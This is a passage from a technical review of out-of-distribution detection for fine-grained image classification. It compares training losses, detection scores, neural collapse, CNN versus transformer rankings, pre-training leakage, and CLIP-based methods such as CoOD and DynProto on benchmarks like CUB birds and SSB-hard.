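This term affected the results more than where the mixing was done. On birds, with mixing weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, FPR95 was 3.50% for MixOE and 12.75% for logit mixing. With the extra term, it fell to 0.37% and 0.83%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.88% to 79.63% for MixOE and from 82.75% to 81.50% for logit mixing. Shinohara and colleagues observe that the term shrinks the logits overall and draws those of outliers towards zero, which can make the known classes harder to tell apart.

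These error rates are far too low to have come from tests on new species. Zhang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 73.3% for MixOE-cut on held-out birds. Every FPR95 that Shinohara and colleagues report for aircraft is a multiple of 1/576, which suggests that they tested on 576 unknown images, but each split has only about 330 held-out aircraft images. The unknown images were therefore probably validation data, which in this design means more web photographs like the outliers used in training. If so, the results show that the extra term helps the model reject the kinds of outlier it was trained on, but not whether it helps with new species.

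### Separating the class from style and background

Li and colleagues look for the cause in the embedding. Photographs of two sparrow species share lighting, colours and often a background of twigs, and a network that encodes all of this will represent the birds as more alike than they are. Their network, DFDNet (June 2026), is designed to keep the features that identify the class and discard the rest, so it does not need training outliers.

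Its first module follows several blocks of a ResNet and removes style. Each feature in a network has an average and a spread, and normalisation rescales it to remove them. Batch normalisation uses the statistics of a whole batch of images, so differences between images survive. Instance normalisation uses those of a single image, which removes that image's own contrast and colour cast but also some differences between classes. DFDNet learns a balance $g$ between the two:

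$$f_{\text{norm}} = g\,f_{\text{batch}} + (1-g)\,f_{\text{instance}}$$

The module then applies a Fourier transform, which describes the feature map as a sum of waves. The strength of each wave (its amplitude) mostly reflects style, and its position (its phase) mostly reflects shape and layout. DFDNet keeps the phase and multiplies the amplitude by a learned number. It is unclear how this removes style, because if the two were recombined in the usual way, multiplying every amplitude by the same number would only rescale the whole feature map. Li and colleagues instead write the recombination as a sum of phase and scaled amplitude, but they don't explain why that should isolate the content.

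The second module deals with the background. An added decoder tries to redraw the input image from the network's features. A class activation map marks the parts of the image that contributed most to the classification, and a threshold turns it into a mask $M$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. With $x$ for the image and $\hat x$ for its reconstruction, the two loss terms are

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert M(x-\hat x)\rVert_2 \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = 1-\lVert (1-M)(x-\hat x)\rVert_2$$

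The first term is low when the decoder redraws the bird well, so the features must retain its details. This could counteract the loss of detail in compact classes, because the decoder cannot redraw a streaked breast accurately unless the features encode the streaks. The second term is low when the decoder redraws the background badly, which should reduce the background information in the features. But the decoder could also lower this term by giving the background the wrong colour, while the features keep all the information about it.

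The table shows fine-grained TNR95 with and without outliers.

| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.4% | 56.1% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| DFDNet | 24.7% | 54.2% | 31.0% | 25.3% |
| MixOE-cut | 29.4% | 68.9% | 40.2% | 26.7% |
| DFDNet with MixOE-cut | 30.6% | 70.3% | 41.5% | 30.8% |

DFDNet trained without outliers gained about three points on aircraft and birds and lost almost two on cars and butterflies. MixOE-cut beat it on all four datasets. Combining the two methods gave the best results on all four, but the lead over MixOE-cut was only 1.2 to 1.4 points on aircraft, cars and butterflies, and AUROC fell slightly on aircraft and butterflies.

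DFDNet helped much more with coarse-grained inputs. Without outliers, it raised TNR95 from 68.7% to 81.4% on birds and from 71.2% to 81.1% on aircraft. When Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time on birds, most of them contributed only to this kind of detection:

| Parts included | Coarse-grained TNR95 | Fine-grained TNR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Batch and instance normalisation | 73.3% | 25.5% |
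| Learned balance between the two | 76.8% | 24.8% |
| Fourier step added | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Reconstruction added | 81.4% | 25.3% |

Using both kinds of normalisation gave the best fine-grained result, and the more elaborate parts did not improve it further. A cleaner embedding makes a car stand out from birds because they differ in so many ways, but a new sparrow may still match a known one even after the embedding excludes the twigs and the lighting.

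## Whether the loss matters when the network and the data are the same

Most of the comparisons so far changed more than the training objective. DFDNet adds modules to the network, MixOE adds images, and *SmoothOperator* used smaller images than the plain classifier that beat it. To isolate the effect of the loss, an experimenter would train the same network design on the same images with different losses, then compute the same OOD score from each trained network. Few published experiments do all of this, and those that come closest disagree about how large the effect is and which loss is better.

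### Four losses on a ResNet-18

Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 with each of four losses: cross-entropy, the prototype loss of Yang and colleagues, triplet loss and average-precision loss. They ran every combination five times and took their known and unknown test images from OpenOOD. They chose the learning rate and the other training settings by accuracy on known classes.

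Average-precision (AP) loss trains a network to rank images of each class above the others. For the class "robin", it sorts all the images by their robin score. The precision of each robin is its rank among the robins divided by its rank among all images. If two robins come first and third, their precisions are 1 and 2/3, the average is 0.83, and the loss is 0.17. The loss is zero when every robin ranks above every other bird. The full loss is the sum over all classes. Ranks change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so the implementation replaces the gradient with an update based on differences between scores.

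| Known classes | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 88.23% | 90.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06% | 87.87% | 91.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56% | 88.85% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.93% | 88.80% | 92.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10% | 80.94% | 80.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18% | 79.95% | 79.85% |
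| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00% | 76.95% | 80.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.21% | 79.32% | 77.68% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66% | 83.54% | 91.16% |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07% | 80.78% | 89.73% |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12% | 74.44% | 84.70% |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.71% | 82.47% | 90.54% |

Near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.42 points between runs, so chance does not explain cross-entropy's lead over prototypes of one point on CIFAR-100 or 2.8 points on ImageNet-200. Triplet loss led on CIFAR-10, but its 0.05-point lead over AP loss is well within the variation between runs. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default in this setting.

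The CIFAR-100 results suggest that accuracy does not determine how well a model detects OOD inputs. Prototypes were 1.1 points more accurate than cross-entropy, but their near-OOD AUROC was 1.0 point lower. Triplet loss was eight points less accurate than cross-entropy, yet it detected far-OOD inputs equally well.

On ImageNet-200, triplet loss was 18.5 points less accurate than cross-entropy, and its near-OOD AUROC was 9.1 points lower. The additional misclassified images probably explain little of the AUROC gap. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour score separated OOD images from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 89.13%, and from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 83.96%. Given that difference, misclassifying another 18.5% of the known images would lower AUROC by about one point. The rest of the gap suggests that triplet loss produced a poorer embedding.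 Genç and colleagues suspect that informative triplets are harder to form when there are many varied classes.

### What else changed with the loss

Genç and colleagues scored the triplet networks by distance and the other networks by maximum softmax probability (MSP) or entropy, so they describe their results as comparisons between combinations of loss and score.

The prototype networks were never scored by distance, so the experiment does not show whether a prototype loss improves distance-based scores, as it is meant to.

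The embeddings also differed in size between the losses. The cross-entropy networks used the ResNet-18's 512 features directly, while the prototype networks used embeddings with 64 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 128 on the other two datasets. In 128 dimensions, the 200 prototypes for ImageNet-200 cannot all be equally far from one another. The smaller embedding may be one reason prototypes fell further behind on ImageNet-200, though nobody has tested this.

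The cleanest comparison in the study is between cross-entropy and AP loss. Both networks end in the same kind of layer, and both used entropy as the score on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 they also used the same learning rate, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, but cross-entropy was 1.6 points better on near-OOD inputs and 2.8 points better on far-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, AP loss was better by 0.6 points on near-OOD inputs and 1.4 points on far-OOD inputs.

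Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to AP loss, because the detector's entropy depends on the scale of the logits, which exact average precision does not determine. Doubling all logits leaves every ranking unchanged, but with logits of 2, 0 and 0, it raises the top probability from 0.79 to 0.96 and so lowers the entropy. Cross-entropy, in contrast, trains the probabilities from which the detector computes the entropy.

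None of the three training datasets is fine-grained. ImageNet-200 comes closest to a hard test because its near-OOD inputs include the hard ImageNet classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. However, its known classes cover many different kinds of objects.

### Losses and scores on dog breeds

The dog experiment of Long and colleagues is a fine-grained counterpart. For the network that learned 100 breeds separately, they tested ten post-hoc scores and five methods that change the training. In the later version of the study, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, so pre-training could not have exposed it to the 26 held-out breeds. The table shows the average AUROC over three runs for some of these methods.

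| Training | Score or method | AUROC on new breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 74.0% |
| Cross-entropy | Energy | 76.2% |
| Cross-entropy | Nearest neighbour | 75.4% |
| Cross-entropy | RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance | 76.3% |
| Cross-entropy | GradNorm | 58.9% |
| Modified | CIDER | 74.0% |
| Modified | VOS | 76.2% |
| Modified | LogitNorm | 76.5% |

LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its length during training, so the network cannot reduce the loss by making the logits larger. VOS generates artificial outliers in the embedding and trains on them. The best modified method is 0.2 points ahead of the best score on the ordinary network, less than the variation between runs. The five modified methods lie within 2.6 points of each other, while the ten post-hoc scores span more than 17 points.

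It is fairer to compare each method with an ordinary network that uses the same score. CIDER uses a nearest-neighbour score, so its 74.0% should be compared with the 75.4% the ordinary network reached with that score, not the 74.0% it reached with MSP. Training for compact, evenly spread classes therefore did not improve detection of new breeds and may have slightly worsened it. VOS normally uses the energy score, and its result exactly matched the ordinary network's with that score. LogitNorm normally uses MSP, and with that score it gained 2.5 points over the ordinary network. But switching the ordinary network from MSP to energy gained 2.2 points without any retraining.

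Comparing training losses can be misleading when the detection scores also differ, as a test with everyday objects from DomainNet shows. For new object classes, CIDER had an AUROC of 63.9%, against 75.1% for cross-entropy with MSP. The cross-entropy network reached only 65.2% with the nearest-neighbour score, so about ten of the eleven points came from the score rather than the loss.

One reason to be cautious about the small differences on dogs is that Long and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained with cross-entropy, instead of training the modified networks from scratch. Such a network may keep most of its features, whatever loss comes afterwards. CIDER or LogitNorm might differ more from cross-entropy, in either direction, if used from the start of training.

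The choice of breeds also affects the results. When Long and colleagues repeated the test with three random choices of known and held-out breeds, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 72.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and fell behind MSP, which it had beaten in the original test. They did not repeat the modified methods this way, so a difference of a point or two between losses could easily depend on which breeds were held out.

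### Birds, aircraft and cars

Wang and colleagues ran the best-controlled test on fine-grained data. They trained a ResNet-50 on the Semantic Shift Benchmark with either cross-entropy or ARPL, which learns a reciprocal point for each class, and averaged the results over five runs. The reciprocal points can serve as an ordinary last layer, so every score computed from logits works with both networks. The table shows the AUROC for easy and hard unknown birds.

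| Score | Cross-entropy, easy / hard | ARPL, easy / hard | Lead of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.1% / 79.4% | 83.5% / 75.6% | 4.6 / 3.8 |
| Maximum logit | 88.3% / 79.3% | 83.5% / 75.5% | 4.8 / 3.8 |
| Energy | 88.8% / 79.1% | 83.7% / 75.5% | 5.1 / 3.6 |
| ODIN | 86.2% / 73.9% | 73.9% / 69.8% | 12.4 / 4.1 |

The loss clearly matters here. On hard birds, cross-entropy beats the other loss by about four points with each of the four scores, while choosing between MSP, maximum logit and energy changes the result by less than half a point. Vaze and colleagues found almost equal accuracy for the two losses on birds, so a difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap.

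With the maximum logit, the results on birds, aircraft and cars are nearly identical to those of Vaze and colleagues, including ARPL's small lead on cars. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. ARPL might also do better on birds with more careful tuning.

On CIFAR-10, which loss did better depended on the score. Wang and colleagues compared cross-entropy with ARPL+CS, the version of ARPL that adds generated images, on six sets of unrelated OOD inputs. Cross-entropy led 93.41% to 93.07% with MSP, but ARPL+CS led 95.05% to 94.38% with the maximum logit.

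Krumpl and colleagues measured how common such reversals are among their 56 ImageNet networks and 21 scores by dividing the variation in AUROC between its possible sources. The kind of OOD input accounted for 34% of it. Another 21% came from the interaction between training and score, meaning that a score did unusually well or badly with particular networks, and this was more than either training or score contributed by itself. When they left out the near-OOD inputs, which all scores detect poorly, the interaction rose to 33%. Their networks differ in augmentation and other aspects of training as well as in loss, but comparisons of losses can also depend on the score. Several popular scores performed best, or almost best, on the standard cross-entropy network, on which their inventors had probably developed them, so a new loss can look worse simply because the available scores suit the old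 one.

*Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* is an example of the opposite result.

That 2024 study used a ResNet-50 for every loss, and the network detected unknown inputs better with a scaled-cosine loss than with ordinary softmax training. But the score used to reject inputs also depended on the loss, so the score may again explain part of the gain.

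*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of training a ResNet-50, each combined with five scoring methods. The first used plain cross-entropy on known classes only. The other two also trained on "negative" classes, which are known to be unwanted. One gave these classes an extra output, and the other, the entropic open-set loss, trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when shown a negative, as outlier exposure does. Almost every scoring method did better with the entropic loss. In one of the three tests, the known and negative classes were both breeds of hunting dog. However, most methods that rejected the negative classes well did poorly on classes absent from training, so a loss that works on familiar negatives may not help with a new breed.

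The choice of outliers can matter more than the loss that uses them. Wang and colleagues trained with outlier exposure on the fine-grained datasets. On hard aircraft, plain cross-entropy reached an AUROC of 82.6%. Outlier exposure gave lower scores, 79.2% with photographs of places as outliers and 66.6% with photographs from the web collection YFCC15M.

### Neural collapse

Different losses may give similar results because they can all lead to neural collapse, in which the features of each class's training images converge to the class mean and the means lie as far apart as possible. The last-layer weight vector of each class also points in the same direction as the class mean (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022, *Are All Losses Created Equal*).

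A simplified model helps to explain why cross-entropy draws the images of a class together without a term for doing so. Suppose training could choose the embedding $h$ of each training image freely, with a small penalty on its length. For a fixed last layer, the quantity to minimise for an image of class $y$ is

$$-\log p_y(h) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$$

This function is bowl-shaped, with exactly one lowest point. It depends on the photograph only through the label $y$, so the lowest point is the same for every photograph of a class. Photographs of a robin in flight and a robin on a nest both end up there. Cross-entropy with a length penalty therefore has the intended effect of a prototype loss's centre term.

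Zhou and colleagues prove that, in this model, the whole arrangement is the only optimum for cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult images. Their proof assumes equally large classes and more embedding dimensions than classes. Earlier work had shown the same result for squared error. DHE imposes the same equal spacing on its prototypes, so a cross-entropy network may approach that spacing without a special loss.

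One way to measure how far a real network has collapsed compares the spread within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between class means, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. For two classes on a line with means at −5 and 5 and a variance of 1 within each, the value is 0.02. It falls to 0.0002 if the variance within the classes falls to 0.01. Zhou and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes with each of the four losses. This measure became small for all four, and test accuracy was practically the same. Smaller networks and shorter training left noticeable differences between the losses.

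The speed of collapse also depends on the loss. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports faster convergence with label smoothing than with plain cross-entropy, so two networks trained for the same number of epochs can be at different stages of collapse. Metric losses may also lead to collapse. In *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022), a supervised contrastive loss did so in the simplified model, although label smoothing did not when the temperature was large.

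Neural collapse could explain why cross-entropy and prototypes were only a point apart on CIFAR-100, but Genç and colleagues did not measure it, and they trained their ResNet-18 for 100 passes, not 800. Neural collapse cannot explain the results of the triplet networks, whose much lower accuracy shows that they reached a different solution.

The theory also covers only training images. Photographs of unknown species don't contribute to the loss, so two networks can give each training image the same features and still give a new sparrow different ones. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusion to ordinary accuracy and leave transfer and robustness open. In the transfer experiments of Kornblith and colleagues, losses with almost the same ImageNet accuracy produced features that differed greatly in how useful they were for identifying birds. The four-point difference between cross-entropy and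 ARPL on hard birds also suggests that networks with equal accuracy can differ in how well they detect unknown species.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train every loss on the same fine-grained classes and compute every score from every network. The losses should include cross-entropy, triplet loss, a prototype loss with and without its centre term, and a spherical loss such as CIDER. The scores should include MSP, maximum logit, energy, nearest-neighbour distance and distance to the class mean. The AUROC of loss $l$ with score $s$ then splits into four parts:

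$$A_{ls} = m + a_l + b_s + c_{ls}$$

$m$ is the overall average, $a_l$ is the effect of the loss, $b_s$ is the effect of the score, and $c_{ls}$ is the amount that a particular pairing of loss and score adds or removes. In a small example, Wang and colleagues' results on hard birds, the two losses differ by an average of 3.7 points across MSP, maximum logit and energy. The scores differ by at most 0.3 points, and no pairing adds or removes more than 0.1. The same calculation with distance scores would show whether a distance loss needs a distance score to be useful.

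Triplet networks have no logits, and Genç and colleagues avoided adding a classifier to them because it would introduce further assumptions. An experimenter could reduce this problem by freezing every network, including the cross-entropy one, and fitting the same kind of linear classifier to its embeddings. MSP and energy would then be computed in the same way for every loss, and the distance scores would need no classifier.

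All networks should have the same embedding size and start from the same weights, obtained without images of the held-out classes. Every loss should get equal tuning. Settings chosen by accuracy can be poor for detection, so a separate group of held-out classes that doesn't appear in the final test could guide the tuning.

Training with five losses, five times each, on three choices of held-out classes in each of two datasets would take 150 runs. Comparing detection scores adds little computation because the scores need no retraining. Repeated runs can reveal differences of about a point. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) compared 13 metric losses on birds and cars with ten runs each. For the contrastive loss on birds, 68.13% of test images had a nearest neighbour of the right species (95% confidence interval ±0.31 points). That study measured retrieval, and detection would also vary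 with the choice of held-out species.

The experimenter should save each network at several points during training and record its accuracy, $\mathrm{NC}_1$ and AUROC. If two losses still give different AUROCs at the same accuracy, whichever detection score is used, the loss itself affects what the network can detect. If the difference shrinks as both networks approach neural collapse, much of the apparent advantage of one loss comes from when training stopped.

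## Whether results hold for other architectures, pre-trained models and test sets

The fine-grained comparisons of losses come almost entirely from ResNets. For example, cross-entropy's four-point lead over ARPL on hard birds was measured with one network design and one set of held-out species, so it may not hold for others. Few researchers have repeated a comparison of losses on several architectures, and most of the evidence on whether results carry over is about detection scores. That evidence is still relevant to losses, because a loss can do well with one score and poorly with another.

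### Large comparisons of architectures

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 525 published ImageNet classifiers on unknown classes at several levels of difficulty. More accurate classifiers tended to detect unknown classes better, as in the smaller sweep by Vaze and colleagues. Networks trained by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, also did consistently better. The best detectors were a group of vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional network (CNN) such as a ResNet starts by combining neighbouring pixels.

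But only some ViTs did this well. Krumpl and colleagues note that ViTs often detect unknown inputs worse than CNNs despite higher accuracy, and suspect that researchers have unintentionally tuned detection scores to CNNs. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, offers the same explanation after testing ViTs and ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN. In those tests, larger or newer networks did not always detect unknown inputs better.

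New scores continue to be tested on CNNs because earlier ones were. *Catalyst* (2026) tests its new score only on CNNs, partly because a fair comparison with competing scores required networks similar to those they had been tested on. This is reasonable for any single study, but it means that a score can rank first in published comparisons for years without anyone knowing how well it works on transformers.

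### CNNs and transformers rank the scores differently

Long and colleagues tested ten scores on two published ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. The table shows the AUROC of seven of them on two sets of unknown classes. SSB-hard is the set of hard ImageNet classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and NINCO's makers checked it by hand for stray objects from known classes. SCALE and ASH alter the network's features before computing an energy score.

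| Score | SSB-hard, ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, ViT-B/16 | NINCO, ResNet-50 | NINCO, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 77.2% | 55.2% | 85.2% | 59.1% |
| ASH | 73.1% | 54.1% | 83.2% | 53.4% |
| GradNorm | 72.8% | 43.2% | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| Energy | 72.4% | 59.0% | 79.5% | 66.8% |
| MSP | 72.1% | 68.9% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| RMDS | 71.5% | 72.7% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.8% | 67.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |

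On SSB-hard, the ranking of the ten scores nearly reverses between the ResNet and the ViT. The three best scores on the ResNet are the three worst on the ViT, and the rank correlation is about −0.70. The ranking does not reverse on NINCO, where the correlation is about 0.25, but the ResNet's ranking is of little use for predicting the ViT's on either test set. Long and colleagues describe MSP and the nearest-neighbour score as consistent across the two networks, and the table supports this, since neither score changes by more than four points.

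Distance-based scores also did well on transformers in two other studies. In *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), the strongest existing scores on a ViT-B/16 were RMDS and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, with average FPR95s of 43.40% and 44.43%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) ranks distance-based scores in the upper tier on transformers for far-OOD inputs, and finds that many standard scores degrade more on near-OOD inputs.

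The transformer design alone does not explain the weaker results. *DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested scores on four ImageNet networks, using photographs of scenes, textures, and plants and animals as unknown inputs. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | ResNet-50 (CNN) | ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | Swin-B (transformer) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 95.1% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 16.5% |
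| Energy | 87.0% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| MSP | 82.8% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |

ConvNeXt is a CNN, yet ASH fails on it as badly as on the transformers. An AUROC near 16% is far below chance, so the score still separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. A likely reason is that ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT normalise their features just before the classifier, which makes many of them negative. ASH deletes the lowest activations, so in these models it removes strong negative signals as well as weak ones. In a ResNet the final features are never negative, so the deleted activations are only weak signals. None of these studies tested this explanation.

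Results can differ between other pairs of CNNs too. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) found that ReAct, a score that clips unusually large activations, was the best of ten methods on a RegNet but poor on a ResNet-50. Yet ReAct did well, at 93.3%, when Wu and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 with the same four collections of unknown images. The two groups may have used different weights or settings. Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct is sensitive to how a ResNet-50 was trained, so naming the architecture may not be enough to reproduce a result.

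### Separating architecture from training

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) made the broadest direct comparison of rankings in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested 22 scores on a small CNN (VGG-13) and a ViT, with four training datasets including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each setting, they identified the group of scores statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

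On the CNN, energy and the maximum logit were most often in the top group for the nearest unknown inputs, while scores based on class means or distances to decision boundaries did best for more remote ones. On the ViT, no family of scores dominated for the nearest inputs, but the best scores for more remote ones included those based on reconstruction error. Such a score measures how much of an embedding is lost when it is projected onto the main directions in which the training embeddings vary.

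But the VGG-13 was trained from scratch and the ViT started from pre-trained weights, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse. One of their measures is the mismatch between the class means and the classifier's weight vectors, which shrinks as a network collapses. It was 0.03 to 0.13 on the CNN and 0.85 to 1.27 on the ViT. If collapse explains the difference, the scores that worked best on their ViT might also work best on a CNN that started from pre-trained weights and was trained only briefly.

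They also used eight such measures to try to predict which scores would suit a new network. A predictor fitted on VGG-13 picked about 8 of the 22 scores for a ResNet-18. The gap between the best of those and the ideal choice was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the best single fixed score. That comparison favors the method because it compares the best of about eight scores with just one. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the gap was 36% smaller for near and intermediate inputs and 65% smaller for far ones. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor.

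None of these studies trained both a ResNet and a transformer with the metric or prototype losses. If distance scores suit transformers better, a loss that shapes distances might help more there than on a ResNet, or it might add nothing because the distances already work.

### What a pre-trained network already knows

ImageNet has a class for the indigo bunting, a small blue songbird that is also one of the 200 species in CUB. If an experimenter holds out the indigo bunting but starts from ImageNet weights, a full training run has already taught the network to separate indigo buntings from 999 other classes. In the terms of Long and colleagues, pre-training has put the features of this species into the Semantic Difference Space, and a short run of further training on other birds may not remove them. The test then measures how well the network detects a species it was already trained on under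 another label.

Long and colleagues trained from scratch in the experiment with merged dog breeds. Starting from ImageNet weights would have invalidated the experiment through this leakage, because those weights already separate all the breeds. Krumpl and colleagues included only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet alone, also to keep unknown classes out of the training data.

It is uncertain how much leakage inflates the usual fine-grained results. *ICONIC-444* compares ConvNeXt networks trained from scratch with ones that started from ImageNet weights, and finds that the benefit of pre-training varies between scores. GRAM, for example, has a notably worse FPR95 on the pre-trained models. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of leakage, because pre-trained weights bring better general features as well as any knowledge of the unknown classes.

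Training from scratch removes the leak, but its main drawback is that it needs more photographs. The bird dataset of Zhang and colleagues has about 37 training images per species, compared with 270 in iNat2021, on which Lang and colleagues trained from scratch, and over 1,000 for most ImageNet dog breeds. A network that has to learn edges, feathers and beaks from 37 photographs per species will probably classify badly, and its detection results will be weak evidence about the systems people use, which nearly always start from pre-trained weights.

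A compromise is to repeat the pre-training on ImageNet without its bird classes. One such run would serve every split of every bird dataset. But it would remove general knowledge of birds along with knowledge of the held-out species, so the results would probably be worse than a practical system could achieve, while results from ordinary ImageNet weights would probably be better. Reporting both would give a likely range for practical performance.

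### Comparing the parts of a bird with CLIP

The leak is much harder to prevent with CLIP, which pairs an image network with a text network. They are trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web so that an image and its caption receive similar embeddings. To classify birds, a user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of an indigo bunting" for every species and picks the phrase closest to the image. The known classes are the species on the user's list. A species missing from the list counts as unknown even if CLIP trained on thousands of captioned photographs of it.

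Galil and colleagues found that the best CLIP model, without any further training, detected unknown ImageNet classes better than 96% of the other models they evaluated. But CLIP can be weak when the unknown classes are closely related to the known ones. On SSB-hard, Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 62.95% for MCM, the CLIP counterpart of MSP, compared with 72.16% for MSP on an ordinary ResNet-50.

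Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a single embedding of the whole image drowns out small local differences. Their method, CoOD, needs no training. It begins by asking a language model to list the visible parts of each known class, such as head and wing. For a test image and a candidate class $y$, it locates each part $p$ with an activation map, blurs everything else, and embeds the result as $x_{yp}$. The main score is

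$$\mathrm{CSS}(x) = \max_y\; P(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{p} P(p\mid x_{yp})$$

where $n_y$ is the number of parts of class $y$ and the sum runs over them. The probabilities come from a softmax over CLIP similarities.

In one of the study's examples, CLIP mistakes a blue grosbeak for an indigo bunting. The grosbeak has orange-brown wing feathers, which the bunting lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both birds get a whole-image probability of 0.6 for "indigo bunting" and a head score of 0.7. If the wing scores 0.6 on the bunting and 0.1 on the grosbeak, the part averages are 0.65 and 0.40. Multiplying these by the whole-image probability gives final scores of 0.39 and 0.24, a difference that comes entirely from the wing.

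A second score measures how well the arrangement of the parts matches a training image. CoOD matches patches of the test image to patches of the training image, finds the shift, rotation and stretch that best align them, and lowers the score if the parts still don't line up. For fine-grained tests, it adds this score to the first with a weight of 0.2. Arrangement helps less in these tests than with unrelated objects because closely related classes have nearly the same body plan.

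Liu and colleagues tested CoOD on CUB. They grouped related species and treated half of each group as known. The other half, along with species that belonged to no group, were treated as unknown. All results below use CLIP ViT-B/16 without further training. CoOD-F is a faster version that compares the part descriptions with the embedding of the whole image, without isolating any parts.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Images per second |
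|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 75.4% | 73.0% | 89 |
| CoOD-F | 92.1% | 31.7% | 85 |
| CoOD | 95.2% | 22.7% | 1.5 |

These gains are very large for a fine-grained test, and they held for a larger CLIP model, where AUROC rose from 77.6% to 96.4%. But CoOD-F already achieves about 17 of the 20 points, so most of the gain comes from the part descriptions. Isolating the parts adds the remaining three points but makes the method nearly sixty times slower. The descriptions need not be words. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with parts found by an algorithm that clusters image regions, AUROC fell by only 2.4 points, though FPR95 rose by 9.5.

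CLIP was very probably trained on photographs of most North American birds, including the held-out species, so the result does not show that comparing parts would help a classifier trained without images of the unknown species. Part of the test is also easier because the species without a group have no close relatives among the known birds. CUB was the only fine-grained dataset in the study, so it is unknown whether the result holds for aircraft or cars, whose variants may share every part.

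### Prototypes built during testing

Wu and colleagues avoid the need to imagine unknown classes by collecting them as they arrive. Their method, DynProto, keeps a small store of up to 30 embeddings for each known class. When a test image looks suspicious, its embedding goes into the store of the class that the network predicted for it. A grosbeak that the network labels "bunting" with low confidence would enter the bunting's store. DynProto then clusters each store and averages every cluster into a prototype of something unknown. The score for an embedding $v$ is

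$$S(v) = \frac{A}{A+5B},\qquad A=\sum_i e^{\cos(v,\,p_i)/\tau},\qquad B=\sum_j e^{\cos(v,\,q_j)/\tau}$$

where the $p_i$ are the mean embeddings of the known classes and the $q_j$ are the prototypes of unknowns. A grosbeak that the network confidently calls a bunting can now be rejected because it resembles the doubtful grosbeaks that came before it.

On SSB-hard, DynProto raised AUROC from 72.16% with MSP to 86.25% for a ResNet-50, and from 62.95% to 86.78% for CLIP. With CLIP, nearly all the gain on near-OOD inputs came from storing suspicious images, and clustering them added less than one percentage point of AUROC.

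Both results depend on a steady supply of unknown images. SSB-hard has about 49,000 of them and the known test set 50,000, so every second image was unknown. Wu and colleagues varied this ratio in a test with CLIP and photographs of textures:

| Known images per unknown image | 1 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 of DynProto | 5.82% | 15.90% | 29.20% | 67.00% |
| FPR95 of NegLabel | 42.10% | 44.10% | 43.80% | 44.43% |

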